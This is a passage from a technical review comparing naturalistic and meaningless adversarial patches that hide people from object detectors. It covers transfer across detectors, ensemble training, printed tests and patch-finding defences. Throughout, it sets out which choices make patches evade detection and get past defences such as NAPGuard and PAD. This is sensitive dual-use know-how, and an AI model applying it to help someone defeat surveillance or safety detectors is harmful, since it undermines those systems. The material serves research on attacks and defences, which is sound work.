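Hu and colleagues don't make clear how they trained their AdvPatch. A footnote gives its source only as "YOLO", and the whole row has a single label, which suggests a single patch. If they trained it on YOLOv2 alone, it beat NAP on five detectors it had never been trained against, even though each NAP patch had the advantage of being tested on the detector it was trained on. If they trained a separate AdvPatch for each detector, all the scores are white-box and AdvPatch's average lead is only 7 points.

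The second possibility seems more likely. Zhou and colleagues also tested an AdvPatch that cut mAP to 4.69 on YOLOv2 but left an average of 43.6 on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and their "tiny" versions, compared with 11.8 in the table above. A larger patch could also explain the difference.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues shows the widest gap. Without a defence, AP for people was 33.89 with AdvPatch, 36.57 with T-SEA and 44.41 with AdvTexture. It was 73.48 with NAP and 71.23 with patches from a diffusion model. This comparison deserves extra weight because the researchers were testing defences and had no attack of their own to promote.

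This comparison has two weaknesses, however. The results don't include a grey square, so we can't tell how much of the naturalistic patches' small effect came from covering the body. The five scores also can't be averages over the whole benchmark, because they add up to about 260, while the benchmark's overall mean of 30.74 implies a total of only 246 for all eight attacks. They probably cover a subset of the detectors, and the gap may be smaller on the others.

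### The same method in different hands

NAP was much weaker when other researchers retrained it. Hu and colleagues reported that their NAP patch lowered YOLOv4's mAP to 22.63, but the retrained patches lowered it only to 69.50 in Li and colleagues' study and 72.64 in Zhou and colleagues' study. Grey squares lowered it to 83.47 and 75.22 respectively, so in Zhou and colleagues' study the NAP patch did little more than cover the person.

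DAP's scores also varied between studies. Guesmi and colleagues, who developed it, reported an mAP of 32.63 on YOLOv3 for their dog patch, but Li and colleagues got 68.07. AdvPatch's scores varied less, at least on YOLOv2, where the three studies reported 2.13, 4.69 and 10.29.

Different scoring rules and patch sizes probably explain only some of this difference. A search through an image generator can get stuck in a poor region, and a method's developers have more reason to try again when it does. Their figures are therefore closer to what the method can achieve, while replications better show what an attacker gets without much tuning. AdvPatch usually does better in both sets of results, but the replications exaggerate how much effectiveness a patch must lose to look natural.

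### On detectors the attacker did not use

Li and colleagues also tested every patch on the other five detectors. Their published averages include the source detector, which favours whichever patch is strongest there. The table excludes the source detector, so each figure is the mean mAP over the five detectors not used to make the patch.

| Source detector | AdvPatch | NAP | DAP |
|---|---|---|---|
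| YOLOv2 | 57.9 | 39.9 | 64.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 47.3 | 40.5 | 61.0 |
| YOLOv4 | 43.3 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| YOLOv5s | 53.9 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| YOLOv5m | 31.6 | 57.3 | 40.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 69.2 | 54.1 | 68.8 |
| Mean | 50.5 | 49.5 | 56.3 |

(The paper prints 59.90 for the YOLOv4 NAP patch on YOLOv3, but the drop printed beside it and the row's average both imply 52.90. With the printed figure, the NAP mean for YOLOv4 would be 48.5.)

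AdvPatch's large white-box lead over NAP disappears when the patches are tested on other detectors. Each method does better for three of the six source detectors, and NAP is stronger in 17 of the 30 pairings of source and target. DAP, which also makes recognisable patches, does worse than both on average, so recognisable patches have no general advantage here.

The source detector mattered more than the choice between AdvPatch and NAP. An AdvPatch trained on YOLOv5m left the other detectors with a mean mAP of 31.6, while one trained on Faster R-CNN left them with 69.2. The YOLOv5m patch even left Faster R-CNN with a lower mAP (12.60) than YOLOv5m itself (19.80). An attacker who doesn't know which detector the camera uses would gain more from choosing a good source detector than from deciding whether the patch should show something recognisable, such as a dog.

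Results from Zhou and colleagues contradict part of this table. Their NAP patch from YOLOv2 left an average of 61.5 on seven other detectors, compared with 45.1 for AdvPatch. They don't name AdvPatch's source, but its very low score on YOLOv2 suggests that it came from there too. Three of the test detectors appear in both studies:

| Test detector | AdvPatch (Li) | NAP (Li) | AdvPatch (Zhou) | NAP (Zhou) |
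|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 64.60 | 44.41 | 47.59 | 56.85 |
| YOLOv4 | 62.64 | 46.07 | 58.74 | 67.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 35.57 | 28.43 | 43.11 | 56.60 |

NAP did better in all three comparisons in one study and worse in all three in the other. Both studies compared single patches, so another training run might have changed either result. The AdvLogo results from Miao and colleagues were similarly mixed.

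### Why some training methods transfer better

A patch overfits when it relies on quirks of the one detector used to make it. Attackers can reduce overfitting by training the patch on several detectors at once (an ensemble), because training then keeps only the changes that lower most detectors' scores.

Suppose each detector's gradient is the sum of a part common to all detectors and a part peculiar to that detector. Averaging over M detectors leaves the common part alone and shrinks the peculiar parts. If each peculiar part has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

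σ²/M · (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

With five unrelated detectors, the variance of the average is 0.2σ². If the correlation between detectors is 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding more detectors can't bring it below 0.5σ². Five closely related YOLO models therefore reduce the variance less than five different designs.

Zhou and colleagues give a similar argument for MVPatch, but their formula has 2ρ in place of (M − 1)ρ. This is correct only for three models, and it implies that the variance falls to zero as the attacker adds models, however similar they are. They also prove that an averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members. That result concerns how well the ensemble predicts, and it doesn't establish that a patch made against the ensemble will fool a new detector.

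Their experiments are better evidence. They made naturalistic patches using each of five YOLO models separately, then one patch using all five together. On three detectors left out of the training (Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv5), the patches made with a single model reduced mean mAP to between 49.8 and 67.3. The patch made with all five lowered it further, to 44.1.

Minimising the average of the detectors' objectness scores also worked better than minimising only the highest score. Mean mAP over all eight test detectors was 32.20 with the average and 51.80 with the maximum. With the maximum, only one detector guides the patch on any given image, so the parts of the gradients peculiar to each detector don't average out.

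Training a patch on several detectors together doesn't always make it stronger. Hu and colleagues trained a NAP patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together. On three other detectors it left a mean mAP of 46.1, while patches trained on each detector alone left 45.1, 53.2 and 42.8. It was also far weaker on YOLOv2 than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone, leaving an mAP of 49.42 rather than 12.06. Perhaps the search found no dog image that worked well against all three training detectors.

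*T-SEA* (2022) gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single detector. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* describes the method as self-ensembling over augmented copies of one model. The copies share most of their weaknesses, so they can't replace truly different detectors. But training will discard a pattern that works only under one exact set of conditions, because it will fail on some of the copies.

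The gain is large. For three of the source detectors in *T-SEA*, the method's patches left the seven other detectors with mean mAPs of 9.16, 14.18 and 40.28, which is 17 to 27 points lower than AdvPatch. Li and colleagues tested T-SEA on some of the same detectors as AdvPatch and NAP, which allows a direct comparison of patches made on YOLOv4:

| Patch made on YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
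| AdvPatch | 42.90 | 22.40 |
| NAP | 31.15 | 45.14 |
| T-SEA | 4.90 | 9.84 |

NAP, a naturalistic patch, and AdvPatch, a meaningless one, nearly tie, with one win each. T-SEA, which is also meaningless, beats both by a wide margin, so meaningless patches can transfer better than naturalistic ones. AdvPatch dates from 2019, and its training did little to make it work on other detectors.

### Might a naturalness constraint itself help transfer?

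There is a reasonable argument that it could. A standard result in learning theory, which Zhou and colleagues cite, limits the gap between performance in training and on new data to roughly

√(c / n)

where c measures how flexible the trained object is and n is the number of training examples. Here the trained object is the patch. Ensembles and augmentation act like an increase in n. A naturalness constraint reduces c, because the attacker can no longer set every pixel freely. The reduction is drastic for NAP, which can adjust only its generator's latent vector. A less flexible patch should be weaker on its source but lose less of its strength elsewhere.

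The tests by Li and colleagues seem to fit this. Mean mAP rose from 19.6 on the source detector to 50.5 on other detectors for AdvPatch, but only from 45.0 to 49.5 for NAP. However, some of the NAP patches were barely adapted to their own source detector. The one trained on YOLOv4 was weaker on YOLOv4 than on any of the other five detectors, which looks more like failed training than useful regularisation.

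A small search space doesn't prevent overfitting, since NAP also overfitted when Hu and colleagues trained it themselves. Their six patches, each trained on one detector, left a mean mAP of 21.8 on that detector and 43.6 on the others. The patches still did better than the grey square, which left an average of 67.9, but they lost about half of their advantage over it on the other detectors.

The closest thing to a matched test compares the MVPatch ensemble with and without its naturalness term. Both versions used the same five training detectors and largely the same program.

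| Mean mAP | Grey | Without naturalness term | With naturalness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five training detectors | 75.4 | 16.9 | 25.0 |
| Three other detectors | 71.9 | 39.4 | 44.1 |
| All eight | 74.1 | 25.35 | 32.20 |

The meaningless patch is stronger in both groups. Its lead is 8 points on the training detectors and 5 on the new ones, where both patches have less effect. Relative to grey, the naturalistic patch has about 86% of the meaningless patch's effect in both groups. That share should have been higher on the new detectors if the constraint helped with transfer by reducing overfitting.

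This test is also limited because it compares only one patch of each kind, and the naturalistic one may have had a looser constraint than the paper states. In the weight sweep, the patch made at the stated setting left a mean mAP of 36.63, and using that patch instead would widen the overall gap from 7 points to 11. The naturalness term also lets every pixel change freely, which NAP's generator does not, and the ensemble may already have removed most of the overfitting that a constraint could have prevented.

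Combining these results with those for the single-source patches separates the effect of the constraint from that of the training. The table gives mean mAP on the same three held-out detectors, assuming AdvPatch came from YOLOv2.

| Trained on | Meaningless | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 only | 47.1 (AdvPatch) | 60.6 |
| Five YOLO models | 39.4 | 44.1 |

The naturalistic ensemble patch beats AdvPatch here, and Zhou and colleagues present MVPatch as the better method for transfer. Judging by the table, the advantage seems to come from ensemble training, because the meaningless patch is stronger both with and without it. Requiring a patch to look natural seems to weaken it much less when the attacker uses an ensemble, though the top row compares two different programs and may exaggerate the loss there.

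### Newer detectors

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, compared both kinds of patch on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, where a lower mAP means a stronger attack. AdvPatch, which has no recognisable content, left mAPs of 16.24 on YOLOv8 and 15.78 on YOLOv9. NAP, which is made to look natural, left 25.47 and 24.12. Their own method, TriPatch, left 7.42 and 6.95. It lowers the detector's confidence in people and also targets the position of the boxes and the overlaps that non-maximum suppression uses. It limits the patch's average brightness and smoothness but doesn't require the patch to depict anything.

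The order matches the older white-box results, but the patches may not have been tested under the same conditions. NAP's figures for five of the six older detectors are identical to those Hu and colleagues published in 2021, so Yan and colleagues apparently copied them. Yan's team used images 640 pixels wide in its own experiments, while Hu's used 416. The scores for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 must be new, because those detectors did not exist in 2021. However, a NAP patch trained by a rival team may again be weaker than one from its developers.

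Yan and colleagues also tested TriPatch across eight detectors. Their table's heading and their text conflict on which axis shows the source detector and which the target, but the general result is similar either way. Patches made on other detectors left YOLOv8 with a mean mAP of 16 or 18, depending on the reading, and YOLOv9 with 20 or 15. They did not run the same grid for NAP, so these results can't be used to compare how well the two kinds of patch transfer.

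Other recent work also suggests that meaningless patterns transfer between modern detectors. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, optimised patterns caused an average relative drop in AP of about 0.37 across several YOLO designs, compared with random patterns from the same palettes. However, the patterns covered all of a person's clothing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches trained jointly on two detectors substantially degraded others, which agrees with the ensemble results.

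Training a patch against a hardened detector may not make it transfer better to other detectors. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternates between hardening a detector against patches and making new patches against the hardened version. On 21 ordinary detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, patches from later rounds were often less effective than earlier ones, though the trend was uneven. One suggested reason is that a hardened detector's internal activations are less like those of ordinary detectors. Transfer may therefore depend more on how similar the training detector is to the target than on how hard the training detector is to fool.

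Patches transfer less well when they weren't made for a detector. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) pasted patches made for image classifiers into COCO photographs, and Faster R-CNN's mAP fell only from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding noise to the images reduced it to 20.89, but the noise alone might account for much of that drop.

Attackers can also avoid the transfer problem by adjusting the patch on the target detector itself. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, which needs only the detector's output scores. It tries small random changes to the patch, keeps moving in the direction that lowers the score, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. An attack succeeds if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below.

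PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer detector. A version that penalised conspicuous patches scored 78.4%, 89.0% and 60.2% respectively. Making the patch less conspicuous therefore barely changed the success rate, but these patches did not have to show a recognisable object, so the results are little evidence of how much the rate would fall if a patch had to look like a dog, for example.

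MohajerAnsari and colleagues contrast their method, PatchBandit, with an earlier naturalistic attack that searched an image generator using only a detector's scores. The earlier attack needed about 110,000 queries, while PatchBandit needed a median of 49 (another of their tables gives 1,079 for the same configuration). However, the earlier attack produced one patch for all images, while PatchBandit makes a new patch for every image, so the difference doesn't show how many extra queries it takes to make a patch look natural.

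### In front of a camera

A patch that works better than others on image files may not do so when printed and photographed. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh printed patches on ordinary paper, photographed them in a controlled indoor scene, and tried to reproduce each change of conditions digitally. With a patch made to suppress every detection in the scene, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.4 under coloured light, but 0.14 when they simulated the same light in software. Light bright enough to overexpose the image made the printed patch useless but did not affect the digital version.

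Changes of shape were easier to simulate. In both settings, the patch tolerated tilts of up to about 40 degrees around two axes and failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. Colour and exposure are therefore the most likely reasons a patch weakens between the file and the photograph. Schack and colleagues tested only meaningless patches, so we don't know whether a picture of a dog would weaken more or less.

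Hu and colleagues printed a naturalistic patch, 40 by 30 centimetres, on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer beside someone in an ordinary shirt, from about two metres away. YOLOv4-tiny, the detector the patch was made to fool, always found the person in the ordinary shirt. It found the person with the patch in 23.80% of cases in a laboratory and 44.33% on a balcony, and the rates in three other places fell between these. This is good evidence that a naturalistic patch can work in print, but nobody wore an AdvPatch shirt, so the test doesn't compare the two kinds.

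Zhou and colleagues made that comparison on the YOLOv2 detector, using 9,681 photographs of volunteers holding images against their chests. They varied the distance from 1 to 4 metres and the angle from 0 to 90 degrees.

| Image held | Kind | Success rate | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | Unoptimised control | 5.03% | 1,194 |
| AdvTexture | Meaningless | 12.72% | 1,211 |
| AdvPatch | Meaningless | 13.57% | 1,319 |
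| NAP, one patch | Naturalistic | 8.32% | 1,646 |
| NAP, another patch | Naturalistic | 19.43% | 1,616 |
| MVPatch, one patch | Naturalistic | 22.60% | 1,438 |
| MVPatch, another patch | Naturalistic | 26.33% | 1,257 |

In the photographs, three of the four naturalistic patches beat both meaningless ones. This reverses the same study's digital results, where AdvPatch and AdvTexture each reduced YOLOv2's mAP to about 5, while the MVPatch ensembles reduced it only to 30 to 32. If the photographs are a fair test, naturalistic patches keep much more of their effect when photographed.

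There are several reasons to doubt that. The most successful patches are the researchers' own, and they were tested in conditions that suited them. Zhou and colleagues write that they "print" MVPatch using an iPad, and they trained it to stay within the colours an iPad can display. AdvPatch was trained to favour colours a printer can produce. AdvTexture is meant to cover clothing, so it loses its main advantage when someone holds a piece of it against their chest.

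The mix of positions may also differ, because the number of photographs per image ranges from 1,194 to 1,646. Success depended heavily on distance. At 1 metre, MVPatch succeeded 71.67% of the time and AdvPatch 63.46%, so the low overall rates come mostly from positions where few patches work. If a patch succeeded in 65% of photographs at 1 metre and 5% elsewhere, its overall rate would be about 13% if 14% of the photographs were taken at 1 metre, and 20% if 25% were. A difference like that in the mix could by itself produce the gap between AdvPatch and the better NAP patch.

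The two NAP patches also differ from each other by 11 points, almost as much as the 13 points between AdvPatch and the best MVPatch. With so few patches of each kind, the results can't establish an advantage for recognisable content. MVPatch was also trained against an ensemble of detectors, which may have helped it cope with the camera as well as with new detectors. To check this, the researchers could have photographed the MVPatch ensemble without its naturalness term in the same positions, since they had already made that patch for their digital tests.

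The newer physical tests don't compare the two kinds of patch. Yan and colleagues photographed printed TriPatch squares, 24 centimetres wide, from up to 1.5 metres away, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, but they report these results only for their own method. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed one patch for a bottle and describe four photographs. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle "chair" in one and "tvmonitor" in another. In the other two, which showed different bottles, it still reported a bottle but drew the box in the wrong place.

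Zheng and colleagues took 540 photographs of 30 types of patch under varying light, distance and angle, and found that the attacks weakened with distance. They were comparing defences, so they pooled the results across patches. Separating the photographs by whether the patch has recognisable content would give a fairer comparison than any of the physical tests above, as long as every patch was photographed in the same positions.

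## What does recognisable content gain against people and defences?

A patch that fools the detector still fails if a guard notices it, or if a program finds it and covers it up. An attacker who wants to avoid both might accept a weaker patch that looks like a dog. Whether this helps depends on what people and patch-finding software overlook.

### How natural people find the patches

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each with a separate group of 24 participants. In the first, they mixed three of their NAP patches with 12 meaningless ones by Thys and colleagues and by Wu, Lim and colleagues. Participants voted for each patch that looked natural to them. In the second, they mixed six NAP patches with six real images. The table gives the reported scores.

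| Survey | Image | Participants who found it natural |
|---|---|---|
| First | Patch by Thys and colleagues | 8.3% |
| First | Patch by Wu, Lim and colleagues | 50.0% |
| First | Two NAP patches | 66.7% and 75.0% |
| Second | NAP patch | 62.5% |
| Second | Real photograph of a dog | 100% |

The naturalistic patches did better, but with 24 voters the margins are small. The two NAP patches got 16 and 18 votes, and the meaningless patch by Wu, Lim and colleagues got 12. The gap between the two meaningless patches was larger, because the one by Thys and colleagues got only two votes.

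Newer image generators produce more natural-looking patches. Lin and colleagues asked 114 participants to rank three patches at a time from most to least natural. Patches made with a diffusion model ranked higher than those from earlier methods, including NAP, and some participants ranked them above real images.

These surveys measure how a patch looks to someone studying it, not whether anyone would notice it on a passer-by. A flawless photograph of a dog across someone's chest might attract attention, while a blotchy print might pass for an ordinary shirt.

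### Noticing a patch in a scene

Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They had surveyed 48 physical attacks and found that 20 of the papers described their attacks as natural or stealthy. Eleven of those papers reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had asked people to judge it.

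For their own study, they rendered 2,688 street scenes in a driving simulator, showing cars that were clean, painted or covered with one of five adversarial patterns. The 126 participants each viewed 320 scenes for 2.5 seconds apiece while a device tracked their gaze, and rated how natural each scene looked on a five-point scale. Clean cars averaged 3.93, and the best attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77.

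MeshAdv looked the most natural, although it did not tie its pattern to a chosen picture. For the three attacks that did, replacing the original pictures (a bird, a Pikachu and a smile) with a cat raised naturalness ratings by 5% to 8%. Viewing conditions mattered more, changing ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away.

Participants also gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the car. This suggests that unnatural patterns attract attention, but the participants knew they were judging naturalness. A better test would give people another task, such as counting cyclists, and ask afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd.

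An attack can also be hard to see without depicting anything. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 participants judged whether single images were "natural and realistic". They accepted images with an ordinary adversarial patch 19.0% of the time, images with a pattern disguised in a natural style 80.7% of the time, and images with a faint perturbation, which depicts nothing, 77.3% of the time.

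Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made a patch that blends into the photograph. Their program chooses a spot where the classifier is vulnerable and the image has a lot of texture, and starts from the pixels already there. It then penalises visible changes with

D = (1/n) Σ |x − x̂| / (σ + λ)

Here x and x̂ are a pixel's values before and after the attack, n is the number of pixels in the patch, σ measures how much neighbouring pixels vary, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same change therefore adds a much smaller penalty in grass or gravel than in a clear sky, where people would see it more easily. The program also keeps each pixel's basic colour and changes mainly its brightness and saturation.

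Dutta and Zhang describe the resulting patches as highly imperceptible to people and found that they got past several patch defences, although they have no recognisable content of their own. But the attack targeted image classifiers, and the patch has to match one particular image file, so it would not work printed on a shirt.

The nearest printable equivalent is camouflage, such as the recoloured CAPGen patches or the AdvCaT clothing pattern, neither of which has to show an object. But colours that blend into shrubbery stand out in snow, whereas a picture of a dog on a shirt is equally plausible anywhere.

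### What patch finders look for

Patch finders process an image before the detector does, and cover or blur any region they flag. Some search for unusual statistics, such as abrupt pixel changes or high entropy. Others search for regions that don't fit their surroundings or that resemble known patches.

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, rely on what they call semantic independence, meaning that a patch and its surroundings give no information about each other. They measure this with mutual information:

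I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of region A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once region B is known. Suppose half the pixels in each region are black and half are white, so H(A) is 1 bit. If every pixel in A matches the corresponding pixel in B, knowing B removes all uncertainty about A, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the pixels are unrelated, the mutual information is 0.

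PAD compares each small window with its neighbours in this way. It also resaves the image as a JPEG at several quality settings, because a pasted region with a different compression history tends to change by a different amount. A general-purpose segmentation model then supplies exact outlines of the flagged regions, and PAD paints them black.

Despite the name, PAD measures semantic independence from pixel values and does not need to recognise what a patch shows. A picture of a dog may be as unrelated to the shirt around it as a blotch is, so recognisable content offers no obvious protection against PAD.

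*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) retrained a YOLOv5 detector to find a single class of object, "patch". Its dataset contains 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic. Training also uses sharpened copies of the images and penalises any difference between the features of each image and its copy. Before searching a new image, NAPGuard smooths regions rich in low-frequency content.

On this dataset NAPGuard found both kinds of patch about equally well, with an average AP of 91.0 for naturalistic patches and 90.3 for meaningless ones. A plain YOLOv5 trained on the same images averaged 52.9 for naturalistic patches and 71.8 for meaningless ones, so naturalistic patches were harder to find without NAPGuard's extra steps. This did not hold for every patch, since YOLOv5 scored only 42.1 on one meaningless patch but 68.0 on the naturalistic patch NAP.

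A defence can also detect a patch without relying on its appearance. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) checks whether the detector finds a person in a small part of the image but loses them when more of the image is visible. This check would expose a patch that looks like a dog as readily as a blotchy one, as long as the patch hides the person from the detector.

They also describe a faster method that uses a surprising property of the patches by Thys and colleagues. Although these patches hide people, their pixels tend to contribute strongly to the "person" class score. Painting grey the 15% of pixels that contributed most let YOLO find 46 of 50 people whom the patches had hidden.

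### Which finders miss naturalistic patches?

Jing and colleagues measured how often three finders flagged at least half of a patch's area. The table averages their results for each kind of patch on Faster R-CNN.

| Patches | SAC | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch (two sizes) | 100% | 25.0% | 100% |
| AdvPatch (three patches) | 35.8% | 32.5% | 78.9% |
| NAP (six patches) | 5.6% | 33.1% | 65.9% |

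SAC, a segmentation network trained on noise-like patches, missed nearly all the naturalistic ones. Jedi, which searches for high entropy, found AdvPatch and NAP equally often. PAD found NAP somewhat less often than AdvPatch, but still found most of the patches.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues shows a similar pattern across more finders. Its dataset, APDE, contains 94 patches on 94,000 images. The overlap score is the patch area that a finder correctly flags, divided by the area covered by the patch, the flagged region or both, with each area summed over all images. A perfect finder would score 100.

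| Finder | T-SEA | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | NAP | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.22 | 20.92 | 31.84 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| Ad-YOLO | 22.39 | 17.85 | 35.90 | 4.61 | 1.84 |
| NAPGuard | 77.18 | 65.18 | 49.23 | 10.59 | 35.01 |
| PAD | 23.88 | 21.35 | 21.38 | 25.45 | 18.60 |
| DIFFender | 8.40 | 8.34 | 11.87 | 13.80 | 7.74 |
| NutNet | 18.05 | 20.80 | 43.79 | 38.86 | 13.04 |

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard were trained on example patches and did much worse on both naturalistic patches. PAD, DIFFender and NutNet rely on other cues, and they detected NAP at least as well as they detected T-SEA. Looking like a dog therefore seems to help a patch mainly against defences trained on example patches.

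NAPGuard scored 10.59 on NAP, far below the AP of 88.27 it achieved on NAP patches in its own dataset. The two measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues made new patches against 11 detectors, so NAPGuard may have learned to detect the NAP patches in its own dataset without learning to detect others.

### Does a small recovery mean a good disguise?

Researchers often judge a disguise by how little a defence helps, but this also depends on how much damage the patch did before the defence was applied. Without a defence, AP for people was 36.57 under T-SEA and 73.48 under NAP, so there was much less to recover with NAP. NAPGuard raised AP by 42.64 points for T-SEA and 7.78 for NAP, bringing them to similar levels of 79.21 and 81.26. NAP's smaller gain therefore doesn't show that it is far better at getting past the defence.

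A fairer measure is the share of the lost AP that the defence restores. Without patches, the 11 detectors averaged about 93 AP. Against that baseline, NAPGuard restored roughly three quarters of the AP lost to T-SEA and two fifths of the AP lost to NAP. These shares are rough because the scores seem to cover only some of the detectors and a blacked-out patch still hides part of the person. They suggest that the disguise has some effect, though much less than the raw gains imply.

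The overlap scores are better evidence that naturalistic patches are harder to find, because they don't depend on how much damage the patch did. But they are a poor guide to how well a defence protects. NAPGuard covered the diffusion patch more accurately than it covered NAP, yet it raised AP by only 2.78 points. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet protected people best overall, though it was only average at locating patches.

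### Unfamiliar patches

Zheng and colleagues explain the difficulty of finding naturalistic patches by their distance from other patches on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), not by their high frequencies. To calculate FID, a program runs two sets of images through a trained classifier and records a list of features for each image. It then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

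FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same averages and covariances. On this explanation, a finder trained on meaningless patches misses a patch that looks like a dog because the patch is unlike anything in the finder's training set. FID is designed for large sets of images, so distances between a few patches are only a rough guide.

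If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch finders on APDE, and AP with the defence in place rose by an average of 15.09 points. The table shows mean AP before and after retraining for each type of patch.

| Patches | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless, in APDE (three attacks) | 55.5 → 72.1 | 65.2 → 71.8 | 76.9 → 85.6 |
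| Naturalistic, in APDE (two attacks) | 69.3 → 76.7 | 71.1 → 77.7 | 75.2 → 85.6 |
| Meaningless, not in APDE (two attacks) | 19.2 → 67.9 | 13.2 → 29.9 | 51.2 → 72.0 |

AP rose by about 8 points for naturalistic patches, less than the average gain of 15.09. The largest gains, nearly 29 points on average, came from two meaningless attacks that APDE does not contain. One of them, the patch by Wu, Lim and colleagues, had left AP at 4.17 with the original SAC in place. A patch can evidently get past a finder without recognisable content, although these two attacks may also be stronger to begin with.

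After retraining, NAPGuard protected people equally well against both kinds of patch in APDE. This supports the unfamiliarity explanation, since a dog patch that NAPGuard couldn't distinguish from an ordinary photograph should have stayed hard to detect. The test doesn't show that a patch finder trained on dog patches would also find patches of flowers or paintings, because its naturalistic patches came from the same two methods as those in the training set.

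### Muted colours against a spectral defence

The wavelet defence by Zhang and colleagues blurs any region with unusually strong contrasts. Combined with a Faster R-CNN hardened against faint perturbations, it kept AP between 89.62 and 92.67 on five ready-made NAP patches, compared with 96.12 without a patch. AdvPatch patches made without knowledge of the defence left AP at 93.21, so the naturalistic patches did only slightly more damage. The scores don't show how much the wavelet step contributed, because Zhang and colleagues give no result for NAP without the defence and most of these patches appear to have been made for YOLO models.

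Zhang and colleagues point out that this defence can also blur harmless T-shirt prints with little effect, because the detector doesn't need the print to find the person. A patch that passes for an ordinary picture of a dog on a shirt therefore gains nothing if the defence blurs those pictures too.

AdvCaT, which uses muted camouflage colours, evaded the wavelet step better than AdvTexture did. In videos of people in printed clothes, the wavelet step with a standard Faster R-CNN raised AP from 0.23 to 85.94 for AdvTexture, but only from 5.94 to 18.95 for AdvCaT. Zhang and colleagues note that AdvCaT's colours limit the contrasts that the defence measures. NAPGuard failed on both patterns, with an AP of 12.96 for AdvTexture and 4.62 for AdvCaT. Camouflage doesn't defeat every defence either, as Jedi found AdvCaT and raised AP to 92.85.

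Attackers who know a defence can often weaken it without adding recognisable content to the patch. Liang, Li and Huang, for example, adjusted a patch's pixels until their own signature method no longer caught it.
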